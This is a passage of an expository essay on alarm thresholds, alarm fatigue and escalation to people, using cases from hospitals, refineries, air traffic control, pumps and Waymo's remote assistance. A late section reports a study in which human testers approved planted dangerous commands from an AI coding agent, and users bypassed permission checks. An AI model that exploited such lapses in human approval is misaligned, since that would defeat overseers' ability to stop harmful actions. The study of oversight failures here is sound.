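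If a skilled pump operator notices small changes early and prevents half of the faults, the predictive value at a threshold of 2.50 falls from 10% to about 5%, as it would after better maintenance. The remaining faults will also be harder for the system to detect if the operator mostly prevents the obvious ones.

A manager who compares predictive values between shifts could therefore blame the alarm system, or even the operators, for a low predictive value that results from good work. The most skilled operators also have the most reason to stop listening to the alarms. Raising the threshold to 2.73 would suit the lower fault rate, but only while the skilled operator is on shift. With a less skilled operator and ten faults a day, the threshold should go back to 2.50.

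### Alerts that state their confidence

An on/off alarm gives the operator the same signal whether a pump has a 0.3% or a 50% chance of a fault. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that also show how likely the event is. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention better without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

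Suppose the pump system marked a call as urgent if its score was above 2.50. About 69 of the 425 calls would be urgent, and they would include 6.3 of the 8.4 faults (75%). An operator who checked every urgent call and ignored the rest would bring the daily cost to about 161, compared with about 409 for answering the same number of calls at random. The operator would pass the 71% break-even point only by recognizing nearly all the faults in the urgent calls.

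Experiments on alarms with several levels have given mixed results. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that such alarms improve decisions when people have nothing else to check. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, likewise describe research in which three-level alarms reduced some of the problems of simple ones. But Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a "maybe" level to their traffic alert, and in their first experiment it made tracking slightly worse. Colcombe's dissertation also found that alerts with this extra level did not make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

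One likely reason is that the "maybe" alerts in the cockpit experiment covered aircraft passing three or four miles away. Three miles counted as a conflict and four did not, so these were the hardest cases to judge, and a pilot still had to look at the display. An alert level is more useful if it changes what the operator should do, for example by separating calls that need an answer within a minute from those that can wait. The levels also need to be calibrated, or the operator will learn to ignore the wrong ones.

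Telling people how reliable the alarms are is simpler, but it seems to have a smaller effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes experiments in which people given this information adjusted their behavior only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. This isn't evidence against giving a confidence level with each alert, because an overall reliability figure can't show people which alerts to answer first.

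### Students and professionals

Most of these experiments used students, who worked for an hour or two and risked at most a small bonus. That could make them more willing to ignore alarms than a plant operator who might be responsible for an explosion. But responding to an alarm was also unusually easy. Manzey's students rejected a container with a few clicks, and their checks always gave the right answer. Real operators may have to walk to a pump, interrupt other work and still be unsure. These differences have opposite effects on response rates, so the students' rates are a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

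Short sessions also can't show what people will do after months with the same alarm. The students in Schuler and Yang's study were still changing their strategies in the third quarter of the session. To get enough data in a short time, researchers also make events far more common than they usually are at work. The lowest base rate in Manzey's experiments was 5%, 50 times the fault rate of the pumps.

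The broad patterns in these experiments are more likely to carry over than the exact rates. People respond less as an alarm's predictive value falls, they check alarms when they can, and they check less when their workload is heavy. The controllers' behavior is consistent with the first two patterns, though it also shows that trained people with good data can cope with many false alarms. But even the least reliable alarms in Manzey's experiments were true 10% of the time, five times as often as the pump calls. Records from hospitals and control rooms, where staff have worked with such alarms for years, are a better guide to whether an operator would reach the 71% that escalation requires.

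## Alarm fatigue and overrides in hospitals and control rooms

At its best threshold, the pump system is right in one of every ten shutdowns. Heart monitors in intensive care have a similar record, and nurses have worked with them for years. In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) recorded every alarm from the monitors in the hospital's five adult intensive care units. In 31 days, 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

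Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They checked each one against the patient's heart tracings, blood pressure and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | Number | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 12% |
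| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 3% |

The overall predictive value was therefore about 11%. The hit rate is unknown because the reviewers looked only at alarms, not at dangerous rhythms the monitors might have missed.

Even a true alarm may call for no response. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. If that one patient's true alarms are excluded, about 1 in 300 alarms for this rhythm warned of an episode that needed treatment.

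For this reason, hospital researchers usually count non-actionable alarms, which include both false alarms and true alarms that call for no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) cites the international standard, under which an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. The paper puts the actionable share of intensive care alarms below 23%.

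A few patients set off a large share of the alarms. One UCSF patient, whose heartbeat showed up only faintly on most of the tracings, set off 45% of the reviewed alarms. Even without this patient, at least 80% of the reviewed alarms were false. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Schondelmeyer, Brady and colleagues (2018), in *Physiologic monitor alarm rates at 5 children's hospitals*, found that a quarter of the monitored beds produced between 61% and 71% of the alarms, depending on the type of unit.

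Recent alarm counts are no lower. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) covers three Swedish emergency departments that recorded about 396,000 alarms in two months of 2023. About 85% were technical alarms, which concern the equipment rather than the patient. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 clinical alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who took a minute to reach the baby would usually have found that the alarm had stopped, so a lack of response to one of these alarms is weak evidence of neglect.

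### Two video studies of nurses

Counting alarms is much easier than measuring how they affect the people who hear them. Christopher Bonafide's group at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tried to measure the effect by filming patients' rooms and timing how long nurses took to respond.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms in their study *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient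 in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Recent non-actionable alarms | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Response time in statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
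| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In the statistical model, response times in both units rose with exposure to non-actionable alarms. The raw ward figures are less regular. Nurses answered the quicker half of alarms about as fast after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after a few, but they took close to an hour to answer some of the rest.

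These results fit alarm fatigue, but other explanations are possible. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each patient was. The researchers also deliberately approached nurses whose patients had many alarms. The two highest-exposure groups contain only 27 and 58 alarms, perhaps from very few patients. A nurse caring for a restless child whose sensor keeps slipping may respond slowly because the last 80 alarms from that child were false.

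The second study was larger and adjusted for such factors. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit, with 551 hours of video and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. It also reports that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, though other circumstances affected it greatly.

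| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| Patient is on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min if not |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none did |
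| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family |

Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

The second study is better evidence on the effect of recent alarms, at least for general wards, because it separates that effect from those of staffing and patient type. It did not repeat the intensive care part of the first study, where the rise was steepest. It also can't rule out fatigue that builds up over years. All of these nurses worked where more than 99% of alarms were non-actionable, so comparing a noisy two hours with a quiet two hours would miss any gradual loss of responsiveness.

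The difference between new and experienced nurses could reflect that slow change, or it could equally mean that experienced nurses have learned which alarms can wait.

### Desensitized, or judging the odds

A desensitized nurse would respond more slowly to every alarm, including important ones, while a nurse who judges probabilities would respond slowly only to alarms that are probably unimportant. A hospital's average response time would look the same in both cases, but only the desensitized nurse is losing the ability or will to react to real emergencies.

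The Philadelphia data mostly support the view that nurses were using judgment. They reached patients about nine times as fast for lethal rhythm alarms as for other alarms, and the hospital reports that nurses respond to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide's group suggests that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate whether an alarm is life-threatening. Most of the circumstances in the table would be sensible to consider in making that estimate. For example, a child who has already needed help today is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call for help.

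Nurses also have to choose which alarms to answer. The cameras recorded about 21 alarms per patient per hour, so a nurse with three monitored patients would hear about 64 an hour. Only one alarm in 235 was actionable. A nurse who walked to every alarm would have no time for anything else, including patients who needed care but had no alarm.

The one-minute figure should be treated with some caution, though, because it rests on at most 50 alarms. There may also be a problem with how alarms were classified. In the group's first study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or if reviewers thought it should have. If the second study used the same definition, a fast response could itself have made an alarm more likely to count as actionable. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a low oxygen level and treat it, which makes the alarm actionable.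 If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, the level may have recovered, and the alarm might not count unless the reviewers spotted the low level on the video.

Nurses' own explanations also suggest that they skip some alarms out of judgment rather than fatigue. At another children's hospital, observers shadowed nine nurses who described their thinking aloud. When the nurses noticed an alarm from outside a patient's room, they went in only 15 times out of 45. Their reasons for staying out were that the alarm had been brief, a parent or colleague was in the room, or they had just checked the patient. But the nurses may have reasoned more carefully than usual because they knew they were being watched. The observers also recorded only about a third as many responses as there were alarms, and nobody knows why the rest went unanswered. Fatigue and judgment can't explain every missed alarm, because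 some nurses mentioned that they couldn't hear one patient's monitor from another patient's room.

The rules of thumb vary between hospitals too. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that many nurses in a neonatal unit with private rooms reported responding faster when parents were present, the opposite of what the cameras recorded in Philadelphia. The nurses may have misjudged their speed, or felt more pressured than reassured by worried parents.

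The Swedish departments provide a rough test of whether heavy alarm loads also slow responses to urgent alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm level 1 alarms, presumably the more urgent grade, and 132 seconds to confirm level 2 alarms. Based on the published rates, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second for level 1 and about 21 seconds for level 2. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to urgent alarms by letting the others wait longer. These times measure how quickly staff confirmed alarms on a monitor, not how quickly they treated patients.

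Whether escalation works for the pumps depends on whether the operator leaves calls unanswered out of fatigue or judgment. Faults cause damage after ten minutes, so the operator has to respond to more than about 71% of the real ones within that time. In the first Philadelphia study, the intensive care nurses with the fewest recent non-actionable alarms answered at least three quarters of alarms within ten minutes, but all the other groups probably fell short of 71%. If the pump operator answered only half of the calls in time, regardless of whether they were real, the daily cost would be about 303 units, compared with 216 for automatic shutdown. If the operator could pick out real faults as well as the nurses apparently picked out actionable alarms, nearly all the real faults would get a response in time.

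The nurses could do this because they knew their patients and could often tell one kind of alarm from another. In the first study, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". An operator who gets only a pump number, and knows nothing else about the pump, has no basis for choosing which calls to answer first.

### Overrides of drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software often interrupts doctors with an alert when they order a drug that may interact with another or that the patient has a recorded allergy to. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by selecting a reason. The software logs each choice, so override rates are among the best-documented measures of how professionals respond to automated advice.

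Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined all 7,098 interaction alerts shown to prescribers for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them, but the reasons they gave suggest that they did not ignore most of these alerts. They chose "will monitor as recommended" in 33% of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" in 27%. In these 60% of overrides, doctors said they would follow the alert's advice, and the software counted an override because the order went ahead. In another 26%, the reason given was that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Nobody checked whether the doctors did what they said they would or whether any patients were harmed.

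Good doctors would also have a high override rate if most alerts were unnecessary. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 80 should lead to a different prescription. At the first hospital, doctors change exactly those 80 orders. At the second, they change 80 orders at random, so they fix only about six of the 80 that needed changing. Both hospitals override 92% of alerts. The rate alone can't show whether the alerts are bad or the doctors careless, because it leaves out which alerts the doctors overrode.

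A better check is whether doctors respond differently to alerts that differ in importance. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, but most of the alerts were poor. The ordered drug matched the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of alerts, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of all alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug before.

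But the doctors' responses hardly varied with the content of the alert. They accepted 1.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 1.1% of the others. They accepted 1.2% of alerts in which the drug exactly matched the allergen and 1.0% of those in which it was only in the same class. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect the alerts and select a meaningless reason for overriding them. The doctors' behavior looks more like habit than the nurses' does.

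Part of the pattern has a more charitable explanation. A doctor who knows about a serious allergy will usually order something else, so no alert appears. The alerts that do appear come disproportionately from cases where the doctor has already decided the drug is acceptable. Skilled air traffic controllers similarly make conflict alerts look less useful by separating aircraft before the alert sounds. Even so, if doctors were reading each alert, override rates would probably differ more between trivial and deadly reactions.

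Masud and colleagues estimate that software could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts because the patient had apparently tolerated the drug. The lower figure covers patients who received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. The higher figure also includes patients whose only earlier dose came before that record, and for some of them that dose may have caused the reaction. The lower figure is therefore the safer starting point, although the records don't establish that every later dose was harmless.

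Interviews help explain why doctors dismiss alerts that the software ranks as serious. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists the 20 most frequent interaction alerts from a teaching hospital, all in the "major-contraindicated" category. General practitioners were the most likely to follow the advice, and hospital doctors were the most likely to consider the alerts irrelevant. One anesthetist said that standard anti-nausea drugs set off alerts almost every day because they can disturb the heart's rhythm. Hospital staff can check for this with an ECG, but a general practitioner may not be able to, so the same alert can deserve different responses in the two places.

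The study included only four hospital doctors and four general practitioners, so its comparison of the two groups is only suggestive. But a community pharmacist in the study identified a flaw in the alerts. The label "major" indicates how severe the harm would be but not how likely it is, and the probability could be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A prescriber needs both severity and probability to apply the cost rule.

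Alanazi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hospital inpatients in which Nanji and colleagues reviewed overrides case by case and judged about 60% appropriate. They also report rates by type of alert, from 98% appropriate for duplicate orders and 96.5% for allergies down to 2.2% for alerts about poor kidney function. If those figures hold elsewhere, a hospital that tried to reduce all overrides equally would waste most of its effort. Doctors would reconsider many sound decisions about allergies, when the serious problem was drug doses for patients with poor kidney function.

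Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of drug-related injury after inappropriate overrides. This is a reason to take such overrides seriously, but without the underlying rate we can't tell how many patients are injured. The increase also doesn't show that alarm fatigue caused the overrides. A doctor may dismiss a correct alert out of habit, haste or a mistaken belief about the drug, and fewer alerts would mainly help with habit.

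### Limits on alarms in control rooms

Unlike most hospitals, industrial plants have widely used numerical limits on how many alarms one operator should get. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
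| Normal running, acceptable | Under 1 alarm per 10 minutes | About 150 a day |
| Normal running, manageable | 1 per 5 minutes | At most about 300 a day |
| Normal running, too many | Over 1 per minute | Above the manageable rate |
| After an upset | Under 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, over 100 is excessive | Over 10 in 10 minutes is a flood |

The two sets of figures agree closely, since one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day and one every five minutes is 288. However, the later standard drew on the same industry experience, so the two are not independent evidence. EEMUA's guide built on plant visits and a survey of operators commissioned by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). ISA-18.2 bases its rates on the time an operator needs to notice an alarm, find the right display, work out the cause, act and check the result. These are reasonable grounds for a planning limit,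 but neither source set its limits by measuring how many real faults operators miss at each alarm rate.

Even without alarms from other equipment, the pump operator's 425 calls a day are well above both manageable limits. At two minutes each, they would take 14 hours. The rule that allows at most 100 calls is within the acceptable range, but its daily cost is 139 units instead of 94 if the operator is perfect. A plant that follows the guidelines therefore gives up some of the theoretical benefit of escalation so that the operator is more likely to keep up.

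An alarm limit still can't replace a threshold based on the consequences of false and missed alarms. Both guidelines count false and true alarms equally, so a plant can meet them by removing useful alarms. A daily average can also hide dangerous bursts. If the pump calls arrived independently, a ten-minute period would contain more than ten only about once a month. But a power dip or a blocked cooling line could disturb dozens of pumps at once, and their calls would arrive together when the operator had the least time to handle them.

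### The Milford Haven explosion

An alarm flood of this kind preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. According to HSE's 1997 report, the events began with a thunderstorm that morning. Lightning started a fire in one unit and disturbed several others. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. The accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage.

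The operators had been pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare where the refinery burned off waste gas. A drum on that line overfilled, and its outlet pipe failed. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about two and a half times the rate EEMUA later called excessive.

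The operators missed the overall pattern, which was that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE found that the plant had too many alarms and had prioritized them poorly, and that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening. A hospital pharmacist in the Australian interviews similarly complained that labeling every alert "major" may make each one seem less important.

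Many of the 275 alarms were probably correct, in that a measurement had crossed its limit. Unlike in the laboratory cry-wolf effect, the problem at Milford Haven was that operators had too many alarms to interpret at once. Raising the predictive value of each alarm would not have solved this, because a single upset can trigger hundreds of correct alarms that are useless together. Grouping alarms by likely cause would have helped more.

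Alarms were one of several causes. HSE also criticized the operators' training for a long and stressful upset, the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and an earlier change to the flare system. A better alarm system would have made the operators more likely to find the closed valve in time, but nobody can say how likely.

### Warnings that people switch off

People may turn an alarm off altogether when nuisance alarms become intolerable. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. Silencing an alarm after checking the patient is part of the job, so that figure doesn't show how many nurses acted dangerously.

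On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic control there had a system to alert the controller when an aircraft flew too low. Because it produced many nuisance warnings, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had changed the software to suppress warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar site. The system covered a radius of only 55 miles, so it could give warnings only in a ring one mile wide.

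The NTSB calculated that the full system would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before impact, which it thought was enough time to warn the crew. It named the captain's poorly executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it as the probable cause. The FAA's suppression of the warnings was a contributing factor.

Nuisance warnings were a real problem, making up 91% of low-altitude warnings in the later US data from en route centers. But suppressing every warning amounts to setting the threshold above any possible score, which is best only if the warnings do more harm than good at every threshold. The FAA's change removed warnings in the area where aircraft descend toward the ground. Uber made a similar choice when it switched off the Volvo's automatic brakes to avoid erratic behavior. Both organizations got rid of frequent, visible false alarms by accepting a risk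 of rare misses, which would stay invisible until one happened.

### How much harm alarm fatigue causes

Researchers have measured alarm counts, override rates and, to a lesser extent, response times. They know much less about how many people are injured because someone had become used to false alarms.

In 2010, a US hospital patient died after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. These findings show that the danger is real but are a poor basis for estimating its size, because investigators examine cases that ended badly, not the far larger number in which staff ignored an alarm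 and the patient was fine.

Michels and colleagues reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Researchers most often measured it with questionnaires, and only six publications used observation or direct measurement. A nurse who scores high on a questionnaire is troubled by alarms but may still respond quickly to the ones that matter. Results on the effects of experience, workload and night shifts conflicted. The review links alarm fatigue to delayed responses, serious harm and death, but did not assess the quality of the studies behind those links.

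Harm from alarm fatigue is hard to measure, partly because serious events are rare compared with alarms. In the month when UCSF's monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If slow responses had made the outcome worse in one arrest out of ten, that would be about two cases. Researchers would need years of records from many hospitals to detect a change in a number that small, and they would still have to separate the effects of fatigue from those of understaffing, faulty equipment and alarms that nobody could hear.

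## Escalating to a person who must answer in time

Calling an operator about doubtful pumps beats automatic shutdown only if the operator catches more than about 71% of the faults among those calls. Alarm fatigue could push an operator below that figure. A shortage of time could too, even if the operator never tired or made a mistake, because each call has to wait while the operator deals with earlier ones.

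### How long a call waits

Suppose the 425 daily calls come at random times and a check takes three minutes on average, with many shorter checks and a few much longer ones. The checks take 1,275 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so a single operator is busy 88.5% of the time. A queue still forms whenever several calls arrive close together, because the operator can't use the day's nearly three idle hours to check calls that haven't arrived yet.

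For one operator who takes calls in order, the standard formulas are

average time to clear a call = average length of a check ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

share cleared within t minutes = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average time to clear).

A pump call therefore takes about 26 minutes to clear on average, and only about 32% clear within the ten minutes it takes a fault to cause damage. If every check took exactly three minutes, the average would still be about 15 minutes.

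| Calls per day | Operator busy | Average time to clear | Cleared within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.8% | 3.8 min | 93% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 5.1 min | 86% |
| 300 | 62.5% | 8.0 min | 71% |
| 425 | 88.5% | 26 min | 32% |
| 470 | 97.9% | 144 min | 7% |

At 480 calls a day, 13% more than 425, the checks would fill every minute and the queue would grow without limit.

If a pump keeps running until someone answers, a late answer is as bad as a miss. When only 32% of calls are cleared in time, the daily cost is about 379 units, compared with 94 with an operator who answers instantly and 216 with no operator.

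A second operator would cut the average time to 3.7 minutes and the daily cost to about 120, not counting any extra wages. Each operator would be busy only 44% of the time, which a manager could easily mistake for overstaffing. Limiting a single operator to 100 calls a day would bring the daily cost to about 156.

The plant could also change the order of the queue. About 69 of the 425 calls concern pumps that score above 2.50, and those calls include three quarters of the faults. If the operator always dropped a less urgent check to take one of those calls, about 94% of them would clear in time.

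### The San Francisco blackout

These formulas assume that calls arrive independently, but one event can cause many calls at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, then waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests spiked, and the backlog delayed some cars on already congested streets.

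Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to state regulators. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total isn't a count of slow replies.

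San Francisco's records show how the delays spread. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so suspending it did not clear the streets quickly. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

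The hotline should have been the backup when a car blocked the road. But according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. A backup that fails under the same load as the main system adds little protection. Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

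One remote worker can serve many cars if requests are rare. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute to handle, the queue would grow without limit once each car averaged more than one request every 43 minutes. Ordinary driving may stay well below that rate, but outsiders can't check. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in.

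Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who answered requests in the order they arrived might have cleared a car to move while another was still blocking it.

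Later official documents don't establish the cause. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that commission staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after requesting the company's procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions. The staff judged whether Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete and left the safety of the cars on the road to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

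That department has set deadlines of its own. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to provide communication links that give first responders an answer within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Companies need far more staff to meet these limits during a blackout than on an ordinary day.

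Uncertain cases tend to arrive together. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. At the pump plant, if a power dip like the one mentioned earlier disturbed 50 pumps, it would create 150 minutes of checks. One operator could answer about three of those calls within ten minutes, and two operators about six. No plant would employ enough people to answer all 50, so the plant needs a plan for the calls they can't reach.

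### Approving commands without reading them

A timely answer is useless if the person hasn't looked at the case. Before making the automatic check in Claude Code the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people do look. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

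Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). A pump operator who caught 13.6% of the faults would bring the plant's daily cost to about 455 units, more than twice the cost of automatic shutdown.

The testers also stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, down from about 17% early in a session, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people at different stages. Testers who got through many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, unless the command's timing was random. Still, we would expect a decline if approving had become a habit.

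Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, so they may have been less careful than usual, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a developer would catch one at work.

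The comparison also lacks false alarm rates for the two reviewers on the same set of harmless commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. Real users reject about 3% of command prompts, and in the company's earlier tests the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those rates had applied in the study, d′ would have been about 0.8 for the testers and 3.9 for the automatic check. These estimates are rough because they mix figures from different groups, but they suggest that the testers were much worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and weren't merely using a stricter threshold.

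Anthropic's records of real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work.

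Users approve 97% of command prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Like a hospital's override rate, the approval rate alone proves little. Comparing it with the rejection rate for plans shows that people do push back when a decision is large enough to be worth reading. But many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so 39% isn't the share of dangerous plans that they would catch.

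Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Adding prompts for safety may therefore reduce human review.

### Sending cases to the better judge

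On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened next. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. (Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally too.)

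The worker answered, but the answer was wrong, and it replaced the car's correct provisional action, which was to wait. Waymo's software can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but here it didn't. The investigators haven't yet determined why the worker was wrong.

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, which implies that the person is equally good at every kind of case. But a person may be excellent at some of the cases the machine is uncertain about and hopeless at others. A method called learning to defer accounts for this by passing a case on when the person's expected loss, including the penalty for asking, is lower than the machine's. The machine's uncertainty therefore affects the decision but doesn't settle it alone.

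Suppose some pump faults cause leaks that the operator can see on camera, while others are inside the bearings, where the operator can only guess. For leaks, the operator recognizes 95% of faults and wrongly stops 2% of healthy pumps. For bearings, the operator stops 40% of pumps whether or not they are faulty. A check costs 0.1 units, as before.

| Suspected fault | Probability of a fault | Expected cost if the system decides | Expected cost if the operator decides | Better judge |
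|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.13 | Operator |
| Leak | 2% | 0.98 | 0.17 | Operator |
| Bearing | 2% | 0.98 | 1.09 | System |

The system is equally uncertain about the two pumps at 2%, but of those two it should escalate only the leak. It should also escalate the first pump, even though that pump is 99.5% likely to be healthy. A rule based only on uncertainty would have favored escalating the bearing over the first pump.

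When the person may answer late, the comparison has to include the default:

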